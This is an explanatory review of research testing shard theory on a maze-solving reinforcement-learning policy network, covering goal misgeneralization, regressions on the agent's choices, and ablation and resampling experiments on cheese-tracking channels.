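# Evidence for goal-like subcomponents ("shards") inside trained reinforcement-learning networks

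## What a shard is and what would count as finding one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a numerical reward follows some of its actions, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Shard theory is the hypothesis that this training produces several separate influences on the program's decisions, called shards, each active in situations like those in which it once led to reward. Many people instead expect the training to produce a single goal, either the one the designers intended or a distorted version of it.

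The difference matters for predicting what a trained system will do in a new situation. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, asked whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Researchers can't yet answer that by inspecting a superhuman AI, but they can look inside a small existing network for the kind of parts the theory describes. In the main attempt, from 2023, researchers examined a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese.

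### Policy networks, channels and activations

The mouse's controller is a policy network, a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The observation is a picture of the whole maze, and the actions are up, right, down, left and do nothing. The network computes the probabilities from the picture in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, which stay fixed once training has ended, then adds up the results and passes them on, often after setting the negative ones to zero. The numbers that the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every picture.

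Networks that work on images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, and it slides every filter across the whole image. Each filter produces one number at each position, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. Because the same filter passes over every part of the image, a filter that responds to yellow will respond wherever the yellow thing is. If the yellow thing moves left, the high numbers in the channel move left too. A researcher can therefore print a channel as a small map and compare it with the maze.

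The maze network learned its weights through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method that alternates two steps. First, the current network plays for a while. Then the algorithm raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, with a limit on how far one update can shift the policy. The expectation comes from a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come.

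The reward is used only during training, to determine how the algorithm changes the weights. The network never receives it as an input. So whatever makes the trained agent move towards cheese must lie in weights that past rewards have shaped. Shard theory is a claim about how those weights are organized.

### What Pope and Turner mean by a shard

Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in 2022, starting with people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of their account from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group where Turner was then a postdoc, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. In its example, someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. Credit assignment, the process that picks out what led to the reward, then strengthens the thoughts that came just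 before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts will come more readily the next time the person is in similar company, which is the beginning of a friendship shard.

*Shard Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, extends the idea to machines. It defines a shard as a computation in a biological or artificial neural network that activates in certain contexts and steers behaviour. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, so the shard becomes more likely to activate again on similar inputs.

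A shard is a computation that influences decisions in certain situations and was shaped by similar past rewards. The network itself must perform the computation, so an observer's summary of the agent's behaviour is not enough. The computation must influence decisions, so a channel that activates at the cheese but doesn't affect the next move does not qualify. It must also depend on the situation, which rules out a pull that is equally strong on every picture. The hardest condition to check is that similar past rewards shaped it, because a trained network contains no record of which rewards changed which weights, though there are proposals for recovering that history from the updates made during training.

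The definition is still broad. A crude habit such as "with a wall ahead and a gap on the right, turn right" would meet every clause, and hardly anyone doubts that trained networks contain crude habits. The definition also doesn't explicitly require shards to be separable from one another, although most of the theory's interest depends on it. An engineer might be able to weaken the pull towards cheese without affecting the pull towards another target if the two have distinct mechanisms. If they share the same mechanism, calling them shards adds little to a description of the network's behaviour. In a more ambitious part of the theory, described on LessWrong's page, the shards of large networks become sophisticated enough that one could model them as negotiating with each other, but a maze-solving mouse is poorly suited to testing this.

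### The rival pictures

The obvious alternative to shards is that the network has learned one goal. An agent with one goal could still head for cheese in one maze and for the corner in another. Suppose its fixed objective gives the cheese a value of 10 and the corner a value of 6, and subtracts 1 for every step of walking. If the cheese is three steps away and the corner four, the cheese is worth more, 7 to 2. If the cheese is nine steps away instead, the corner is worth more, 2 to 1. One goal can therefore explain a good deal of context-dependence, as long as the agent's choices follow from a stable weighing of outcomes. It is harder for one goal to explain choices that also depend on things that should be irrelevant to any such weighing, or a part of the machinery that works without the rest.

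A second rival denies that there are any goals at all. On this view the network is a bundle of reflexes, a long list of "in this sort of picture, make this sort of move", and words like "pursue" come from the observer. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to make the disagreement precise. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and moves that a policy produces. One explanation treats the policy as an "agent" with some reward function $R$, the other as a "device" $d$ that simply maps what it observes to an action:

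$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate goal or device. If the first sum is larger, the behaviour looks goal-directed.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid, where a device could respond only to the type of cell in front of it. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led reliably to the wrong square, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the test is a sanity check on the definition and not a finding about trained networks. They also concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The method explains each trajectory with one reward function at a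 time, so it can separate goals from reflexes but doesn't count the goals. An agent that went to the cheese in one run and to the corner in another could be classed as goal-directed in both.

The remaining rival view is that behaviour varies with context but the network may not divide into separate parts. Every reward changes weights throughout the network, so training may well produce one big circuit in which each feature draws on many others and no part deals only with the cheese. Image-recognition networks provide some evidence for this, because their curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and each higher feature relies on many lower ones. Language models seem to contain more self-contained circuits, so the answer may differ between kinds of network. It may also differ between stages of the same network, which could track objects separately but still combine everything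 into a single decision at the end. Such a network would have modular perception without modular values, and an experimenter who found only the perception could easily mistake it for the values.

### The maze agent

The maze was an attractive test because of a known failure there called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. Under the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while the agent explanation still accounts for its behaviour better than the device explanation does. If an agent simply stops acting competently when conditions change, that is a failure of capability instead.

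Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually going straight past the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced this failure and found that modest variety in training removes it. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect them wherever they were. In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a lot. So the failure depends on how closely the intended goal (the coin) is correlated with its proxy (the end of the level) during training.

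In the maze version, the intended target is the cheese and the stand-in is the top-right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger with the idea for this kind of task, and still uses a rebuilt version of the maze as a test. Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the corner square every time, and the resulting agent ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around the corner, and were surprised that the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

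The network at the centre of the shard work is one of fifteen described by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The *n*th network was trained with cheese only on random free squares within the top-right *n*×*n* squares of each maze. They mostly studied the network with *n* = 5, a sensible choice because it is an in-between case. An agent that only knew how to reach the corner square would often miss the cheese by a few steps, so training must have taught the network something about cheese as well as the top right.

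The network has 3.5 million parameters (its adjustable weights) and 15 convolutional layers, which makes it hard for a person to understand, though it is tiny compared with any current language model. About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers each, 32,768 in all. Its input is a 64×64-pixel colour image of a 25×25 grid, with extra wall around the smaller mazes. Training ran for 200 million steps of play on 100,000 generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of +10 and ended the episode. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. If the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge, they do so at a single square, called the decision square.

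The network also has no memory. It computes each move from the current picture alone, so "pursuing the cheese" cannot be a decision that the agent makes once and then sticks to. The pull toward the cheese has to arise again at every square, and one step can be enough to change where the agent heads.

When the cheese is placed outside the region it occupied in training, this agent goes to the cheese in some mazes, up towards the corner in others, and in a few ends up at neither. This mixture interested shard theorists. Their study was not independent of the theory, since Turner, who had co-written the theory, proposed and supervised it. However, the researchers did not train the network, so they had no chance to build it to suit the theory.

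### Four questions, and what could answer them

To say that the maze network contains shards is to make several claims at once, and they can fail separately. It helps to ask:

1. Is there more than one goal?
2. Does the situation select among the goals?
3. Can an experimenter change each one without changing the others?
4. Did each come from particular rewards?

A bundle of reflexes fails the first test. So does a single fixed objective, although its behaviour can make it appear to pass the first two. One big circuit could pass both of those and fail the third. A network might fail the fourth because its separable parts owe more to its architecture than to its history of rewards, in which case its modularity would do little to confirm shard theory.

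Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers can run an agent in thousands of mazes and record where it goes. This can show that the agent's choices aren't random. Mini and colleagues, for example, could predict them fairly well from a few distances in the maze. But the same behaviour usually fits several goals, as Langosco and colleagues say of their own agents. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Watching it find yellow lines could not have shown whether colour or shape mattered more.

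A well-chosen test can rule out some explanations of an agent's behavior, but only those that someone has thought of. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, so the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran on through it in all 114 trials. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The network's two outputs tracked different proxies for the coin, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a single goal to a network.

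Looking inside the network adds correlations. If a channel has high values wherever the cheese is, the network has information about the cheese's position at that point, but this doesn't show whether the network uses the information, or for what. During training the cheese was always near the top right, so its position would have helped the network locate the top right. A channel that tracks the cheese could therefore be part of how the network reaches the corner. And someone who searches 128 channels for a particular pattern will probably find some that seem to fit it.

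Interventions are stronger evidence because they test whether a part affects what the network does. The experimenter changes some activations, lets the network finish its computation and sees whether the move changes. Ablation sets the activations to zero or another neutral value, while resampling replaces them with the values the network computes on a different maze. If a set of channels matters only through the position of the cheese, then values from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect it. Because this prediction could easily have failed, testing it gives better evidence than suggestive pictures do. Mini and colleagues also used clamping, which fixes an activation at a value the experimenter chooses.

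None of these methods is foolproof. Ablation can damage the network in general, so a drop in cheese-seeking is weak evidence unless the network's other behaviour stays intact. Clamping may push an activation far beyond its normal range, in which case the result shows what the network can be made to do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. A null result is also ambiguous, since a second circuit may be doing the same job. Even a clean success may come from changing something other than a goal, just as typing a new address into a car's navigation system changes where the car goes, though the address is not the driver's motive.

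Showing separability takes more than one successful edit. The experimenter would want to weaken the pull of the cheese without changing the pull of the corner, and then do the reverse. Editing a finished network also can't show which rewards produced the part being changed. Testing that requires varying what is rewarded during training. The fifteen maze networks do this in a limited way, since they differ in how far from the corner the cheese could appear.

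## Inferring more than one goal from the maze agent's choices

A maze can help separate the agent's possible goals only if those goals require different moves. When the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, an agent heading for the corner reaches the cheese anyway and the episode ends, so its path doesn't show which of the two it was seeking. The useful mazes have a decision square, where the agent must choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Newer versions of the task keep this distinction; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls levels "distinguishing" when seeking the cheese and seeking the corner require different moves.

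### Drawing the agent's tendencies as arrows

Single runs are a poor guide to these choices. The agent draws each move at random from its action probabilities, so one unlikely draw can change where it ends up. Mini and colleagues therefore mapped what the agent tends to do everywhere in a maze. They put the mouse on each free square in turn, ran the network and recorded the five action probabilities. Then they drew one arrow per square, with a horizontal part $x$ and a vertical part $y$:

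$$x = P(\text{right})-P(\text{left}), \qquad y = P(\text{up})-P(\text{down})$$

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to moving right, 0.1 to left, 0.3 to up, 0.05 to down and 0.05 to doing nothing. The arrow then extends 0.4 to the right and 0.25 upwards. The network has no memory, so its probabilities at a square don't depend on how the mouse got there, and one diagram covers every route through the maze. The arrows lose some information, because at a square without one, the mouse might stay put or be equally likely to go left and right.

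In many of the diagrams, the arrows close to the cheese lead to it and the others lead up and to the right. The cheese can attract the mouse only at very short range. In one maze, a mouse three squares north of the cheese heads for the top right instead. But the researchers chose which diagrams to publish partly because they were interesting, and they acknowledge that the selection is biased, so they needed a random sample to find out what the agent usually does.

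### Three distances that predict the choice

Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 random mazes and ran the agent once in each. They excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, where it had always been during training. That left 5,239 mazes. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

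They then tried to beat that guess with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. They began with eleven features, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right, and ended up with three. Fitted on 80% of the mazes and tested on the rest, the three-feature model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Its error rate was 17.6%, compared with 28.6% for always guessing "cheese". The fitted model is

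$$\log\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{1-P(\text{cheese})}=1.355-1.405\,c-0.577\,s-0.516\,e$$

where $c$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $s$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $e$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three coefficients are negative, so a greater distance of any kind makes the agent less likely to get the cheese. They can't be effects per square, though. With raw distances, cheese ten squares from the corner would have almost no chance of attracting the agent, so the researchers presumably rescaled the distances first. They also warn readers not to rely on the sizes of the coefficients, and rest their case on the signs.

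The same team reported how accuracy changed when they dropped each distance from the regression. They also repeated the regression on thirteen networks trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes per network.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it | Sign across the 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | -1.405 | 75.9% | negative in all 13 |
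| Decision square to cheese, in steps | -0.577 | 81.9% | negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | -0.516 | 81.7% | negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly matters most. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, the mouse won't make a detour of even two squares.

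### Why straight-line distance looked like a shard

The researchers were most excited by the effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. This can differ from walking distance because walls can put two neighbouring squares a long walk apart. An agent that simply valued cheese and disliked delay would be influenced by walking distance. If it discounts future reward by a factor $\gamma$ per step, cheese that is $n$ steps away is worth $10\gamma^n$, which doesn't depend on straight-line distance. The agent should then make the same choice in two mazes with the same walking distances to the cheese and to the corner, even if the cheese is closer in a straight line in one of them.

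Shard theory suggests a different explanation. During training, when moving towards cheese led to reward, the cheese was mostly close to both the mouse and the top right. If those rewards built a cheese shard, it should activate more strongly in similar situations, and cheese just behind a wall is more similar to them than cheese across the maze. A test for a straight-line effect was the only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began. The team therefore did not invent this explanation after seeing the data, which counts in its favour.

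An agent with a single, fixed goal would also show the same effect if it misjudged path lengths because its network partly relied on straight-line distance as a rough substitute for counting steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing what an agent can do with what it is trying to do. They told a language model to reach one goal square in a grid and found that its moves became less accurate the farther it was from the goal, though distance had an independent effect mainly in the larger grids. A language model reading a text map is a very different system from the maze network, but the warning still applies because distance can weaken an agent's pursuit of a goal without a second goal taking over.

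### How well the straight-line effect holds up

The straight-line distance and the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of .886, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Dan Braun, commenting on the team's first forum post, pointed out that even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading.

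Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, replied with a longer analysis. They computed variance inflation factors, which measure how much a feature's overlap with the others blurs its coefficient. A value above 4 is a common warning sign. The two distances to the cheese came out at 4.64 and 4.66, while the distance from cheese to corner came out at 1.05, which is almost no overlap. They then checked whether the signs were stable. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, with six features in the model, only the three chosen distances kept the negative sign that each has when used alone. In 200 further regressions on random subsets of the features, neither distance to the cheese ever changed sign. The distance from cheese to corner did so a few times, although the later paper says that it never did. (The paper also prints the straight-line coefficient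 in the six-feature model as positive where the forum post has it negative. That is probably a misprint, since both describe its sign as stable.)

This is a reasonable answer to Braun's worry about signs, but it doesn't establish that straight-line distance matters much. The random splits all reuse the same runs, so any peculiarity of that sample will recur across them. A coefficient can also be reliably negative while contributing very little. Dropping straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and dropping the step count lowers it by 0.5. Dropping both lowers it by about 5 points, to 77.3%, so either distance alone provides most of the accuracy gained from including both.

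Other evidence favours the step count over straight-line distance. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the agent reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Mazes that vary only the straight-line distance are harder to build, and the researchers' experience with those was "mixed and limited". When Grietzer and Turner ran the regression on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping straight-line distance did not reduce its accuracy. They ended up confident about the other two distances but only weakly confident about straight-line distance. Turner added that he would no longer have made it a headline result.

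The results from the other networks are similar. In those with cheese regions of 3×3, 11×11 and 12×12, the coefficient for straight-line distance is exactly zero. The regression penalizes large coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful features to zero. In the 14×14 network the coefficient is slightly positive, at 0.150, and in two others it is negative but smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. With only about 550 mazes per network, the regression could miss a small effect. Still, the paper's statement that cheese-seeking is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness is stronger than these numbers justify.

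### One objective or several influences

The distance from the cheese to the corner supports context-dependence better than the straight-line effect does, so there is still a case for context-dependence without that effect. This distance overlaps little with the other two, dropping it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, and its effect has the same sign in every network. An agent with one fixed value for cheese and another for the corner would have no obvious reason to value cheese more when it is near the corner.

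A slightly more complex single objective might account for both of the well-supported effects. Grietzer and Turner themselves describe an agent that gains some value on every turn, more of it the closer it is to the top right, plus a fixed bonus for touching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would give up little of its per-turn value to fetch cheese near the corner, but more to fetch distant cheese. Grietzer and Turner doubted that this objective would fit the data in detail, but they hadn't tested it and thought it deserved "a fair shot".

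Another result is also weaker evidence for shards than the team thought. In the first version of the analysis, Mini and colleagues used a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region, and got 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%. The coefficient on this distance was positive, so the agent went for the cheese more often when the corner was far away. The team had expected the opposite, because a decision made far from the corner looks less like the ones rewarded in training. But an agent weighing two destinations would behave this way. As one reader replied, the sign makes perfect sense because a long walk to the corner makes it less attractive, and the same is true of the cheese.

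The longer analysis treated this feature as a statistical artifact, partly because its sign reverses when it is the only feature in the model. That test may be too strict, because the feature used alone also picks up the effects of the distances it is correlated with. Its sign after controlling for those distances could be more accurate. The published regressions don't settle which sign is right, and the question deserves more attention than it got because it bears directly on whether the agent compares the distances to its possible goals.

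Another objection in the comments is that the network is too weak to be informative, and that a better learning algorithm would produce an agent that almost always finds the cheese. Turner disagreed, replying that the network reaches the cheese in nearly every training episode, as does a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. This is good evidence that the network had mastered its training task, but weak evidence about how a different algorithm would generalize.

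### Where "the corner" breaks down

This section has so far treated the corner as the agent's second destination, but that turned out to be too simple. In one of the team's standard mazes, the agent stops well below the top-right 5×5 region when there is no cheese. Mini and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later corrected themselves, saying that the agent does seem to have some kind of top-right goal but that its goals are "richer than" those two combined.

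*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the same network in a 15×15 maze with no walls or cheese. The arrows led to the top-right corner only from squares near the edges and the other corners, and had no clear direction in the middle of the room. If the agent had a plain goal of reaching the top-right corner, they should have led there from every square. The study then added cheese in each of the four corners and near the centre. Each time, the arrows changed a lot close to the cheese and hardly at all far away, although probes of the network's activations could detect the cheese from anywhere in the room.

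This makes "go to the corner" look less like a destination and more like a set of habits that carry the mouse up and right when there is a wall to follow. But the agent had never been in an open room during training, so its aimless movement there may be a response to unfamiliar input, and the test covers only one network and one size of room. The test also can't restore support for the straight-line effect, although its author suggests it does. Without walls, step distance and straight-line distance rise and fall almost together, so either could explain why cheese attracts the mouse only from nearby.

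### What predictable choices can show

Mini and colleagues treat the success of their regression as evidence that the agent pursues several goals, each in different circumstances. But the choices of an agent with a single stable ranking of outcomes would also be predictable.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide a good comparison. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. For each agent they fitted one score per object, with the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ given by

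$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This figure isn't comparable with the cheese agent's 82.4%, because that regression had to predict single runs. The figure also averages over many mazes, so it can't show whether an agent's preferences shift with distance. But a single list of scores predicted most of these choices, even though the agents' training hadn't required their preferences between unfamiliar pairs to be consistent.

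Better behavioural tests are possible. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally, which the maze agent plainly doesn't. A more practical test is whether the agent's priorities stay the same as it moves through one maze. If an agent with a fixed objective turns towards the cheese, it should not turn back a step later, when the cheese is closer and nothing else has changed. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that the maze agent's priorities do shift in this way. Their regressions couldn't detect it because they used only one decision per maze. The arrow diagrams cover every square, so they could show such reversals, but the analysis doesn't include a count of them.

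## Finding the channels that follow the cheese

The maze agent's choices fit more than one account of its goals, so Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for parts that respond to the cheese. They chose eleven of the 128 channels in one layer. Most of their later experiments edit those channels, so the conclusions depend on how the team chose them and whether they do what the team supposed.

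### The layer and the first channel

The network processes the picture in three large blocks. Each begins with a convolutional layer and a pooling step, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood and so halves the width and height of the grid. Two residual blocks follow, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The team studied the activations after the first residual block of the second large block. By that point, two pooling steps have reduced the 64×64-pixel picture to a 16×16 grid. The maze is 25 squares wide, so each number in a channel covers a patch about one and a half squares across, and a channel can show roughly where the cheese is but not its exact square.

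The team began by running the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without. They subtracted one layer's activations on the second picture from its activations on the first, which left the effect of the cheese on that layer. They first used this difference to weaken the agent's cheese-seeking. Peli Grietzer then went through the channels involved, one at a time. In channel 55 he found positive values at the cheese, typically around 0.6, and values around -0.2 across most of the rest of the grid. Moving the cheese in a maze editor moved the positive patch with it.

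### What happened without channel 55

Grietzer next set every activation in channel 55 to zero and compared the arrow diagrams for dozens of mazes before and after. The pull towards the cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and he noticed no other change in behaviour. The team wondered whether they had found a subshard, a smaller circuit that forms part of a cheese shard.

The absence of other changes suggests that the edit did not simply damage the network. But the team published no numbers for this experiment, and "no other change" means only that Grietzer saw none. He was looking for a change near the cheese, so he could more easily have missed a small change elsewhere.

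Setting this channel to zero is close to deleting the cheese from it, though not identical. The next residual block starts by setting negative numbers to zero, so -0.2 and 0 have the same effect there, and zeroing the channel removes only the positive patch at the cheese. But the residual connection also carries the original negative numbers past that block to a later convolution, and zeroing the channel removes those too.

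The channel 55 experiment has no published control and falls short of what researchers now expect of an ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of a small language model, recommends a check that the edit does what the experimenter intended, a measure that has room to get worse, and matched controls on data not used to choose the component.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) found that a control can change the conclusion of an ablation experiment. They worked with image-recognition networks, replacing the output of one block at a time with its average and measuring the loss of accuracy. Then they made an edit of the same size at the same place, but shuffled it across the channels so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, the real and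 shuffled ablations did almost the same damage, with an average difference that was very probably below 0.05 percentage points. In another network, DeiT-Small, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points. The damage from an ablation can therefore reflect what a part computes or mostly just where the edit is made. For channel 55, it more likely reflects what the channel computes, because a shuffled edit would probably not have weakened cheese-seeking and left everything else alone. A size-matched control would have been an easy way to check this.

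### Choosing eleven channels by eye

Grietzer and Turner then looked through all 128 channels for others whose activations visibly moved with the cheese. They found eleven, counting channel 55: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

These channels are unlikely to have matched the cheese's location by coincidence. A peak placed at random on the 16×16 grid would land on the cheese's cell about once in 256 tries, and these channels followed the cheese through several positions. It is less clear where the list should end, because the team gave no threshold for what counts as tracking and no figure for how often a second person would pick the same channels. Someone scanning by eye could easily miss a channel that responds faintly to cheese, or that marks it with a dip instead of a peak.

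Scoring every channel, for example by how often its largest activation lies next to the cheese, would not have been hard, and it would have shown whether the eleven form a distinct group or are the top end of a continuous range. A continuous range would be awkward for shard theory, because a cheese mechanism without a clear boundary is harder to treat as a separate part. The eleven also differ from one another. For some of the later clamping experiments, Mini and colleagues used only seven "effective" channels, leaving out 7, 42, 44 and 99.

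Apart from channel 55, the team picked the channels by how they looked, not by how strongly they affected the agent's moves. One advantage of this was that a test of the channels' effect on behaviour could have failed.

### Why a cheese detector has to follow the cheese

During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of its maze, yet channel 55 also marks it in the bottom left. That looks like an impressive piece of generalization, but it follows almost automatically from the way a convolutional layer works. In one dimension, with input $x$ and filter weights $w$, the layer's output at position $i$ is

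$$y(i)=\sum_j w(j)\,x(i+j)$$

The weights depend on the offset $j$ and not on the position $i$. Now shift the picture by $d$, so that the new input is $x'(i)=x(i-d)$. The new output is

$$y'(i)=\sum_j w(j)\,x(i+j-d)=y(i-d)$$

which is the old output shifted by the same distance. Setting negative numbers to zero doesn't disturb this property, and neither does adding a block's input back in. Pooling preserves it only for shifts by whole steps of the smaller grid, and the edges of the picture cause some exceptions. Apart from these, a filter that has learned to detect cheese in the top right will detect it anywhere, even if the agent never earned a reward for cheese anywhere else.

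Tracking is thus good evidence that the network detects cheese, but weak evidence that the network has a goal of reaching it. A network trained to avoid cheese would need a cheese detector too. The maze network must also detect where the mouse is, because it has no memory. If some of its channels follow the mouse, that wouldn't show that the network has a goal of reaching the mouse.

One reader of the team's forum post asked why cheese near the corner attracts the agent so much more than cheese elsewhere if the filters treat every position alike. Turner replied that, by the same reasoning, it would be surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right at all. The likely explanation for both is that the network isn't convolutional all the way through. Near the end, it flattens its grids into one long list of numbers and applies a separate weight to each, so it can treat the top right differently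 from the bottom left. At least part of the context-dependence in the agent's behaviour therefore probably arises after the eleven channels.

Another reason to think so is that a small filter passes information only a short way in each layer. Mini and colleagues worked out that, by the layer they studied, a pixel in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only a 5×5 patch of each channel, or 25 of its 256 activations. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect a 10×10 patch. In a full-size maze, a mouse in the bottom-left corner can't affect the activations around cheese in the opposite corner, so those activations can't depend on how far the mouse would have to walk. If the network weighs the length of the walk against reaching the cheese, it must do so in a later layer.

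The patches are still large enough that an activation at the cheese can depend on a wide area around it, including the walls. So a channel may peak at the cheese while the height and shape of that peak depend on other things in the maze.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

The team used resampling to test whether and how the channels affect behaviour. The technique comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a proposal by the AI safety organization Redwood Research for testing explanations of how a network works. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. If the explanation is right, replacing that part's activations with those from an input that differs only in those ways should leave the output unchanged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a part that is said to detect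 whether its input is even. Its activation on one even input should work just as well in place of its activation on another.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, the more common methods are to replace activations with zero or with their average. Redwood Research objected that both can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal operation. They also test how the network would perform without the part, which is a slightly different question. Resampling uses an activation that the network produces for a different input, so the part keeps its usual range of values and loses only its connection to the current input.

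The team hypothesized that the eleven channels in the maze network affect the agent's moves only by conveying where the cheese is in the picture. To test this, they ran the network on a second maze, the donor, and recorded the values of the eleven channels. They then ran the network on the original maze with the mouse on each free square in turn, each time replacing the eleven channels' values with the donor's and leaving the other 117 channels alone. If the hypothesis is right, the donor maze should affect the agent's behaviour only through the position of its cheese.

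*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes full causal scrubbing as intervening on every connection in the network. The maze hypothesis makes no claim about what the other 117 channels carry or how later layers use the eleven, so the team had only those eleven to replace. Even a perfect result would have explained only one of the inputs to the agent's decision.

The arrow diagrams support the hypothesis. In one maze, a donor with its cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.2% on average, while a donor with its cheese elsewhere changed them by 1.3%. But another same-place donor had a larger effect than the one shown. When the donor's cheese was near the top right, the mouse headed for that spot, but when the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right. The agent also often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right, so this doesn't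 count against the hypothesis.

### How often the agent's move changed

In a larger test of 200 mazes, the team checked whether resampling changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square. It did in 40% of cases when the donor had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The gap of 29 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. The comparison should also control for general damage from the swap, because both kinds of donor supply real activations for the same eleven channels from an unrelated maze. This is the best evidence that the channels affect the agent's moves by encoding the cheese's position.

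A better benchmark for the 40% than 100% would be how often moving the real cheese to the donor's position changes the agent's preferred move, but Mini and colleagues don't report this. Even moving the real cheese should change nothing if the agent was going to the corner anyway and the new position is also unattractive, or if the new position lies down the same branch as the old one. The 40% also includes any change of move, whether or not the new move leads towards the donor's cheese.

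In 11% of mazes, differences that were supposed to be irrelevant to these channels changed the agent's preferred move, which is a problem for the strict form of the hypothesis. The team accepted this and concluded that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position.

### The average over all squares

The second measure makes the hypothesis look worse. For each of 30 mazes, the team compared the action probabilities before and after resampling on every free square, and averaged the differences. They used the total variation distance, which for two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

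$$D(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

The distance between the two policies' move probabilities is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the policies have no possible move in common. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest. In the second condition, the donor could be any other maze, regardless of where its cheese was.

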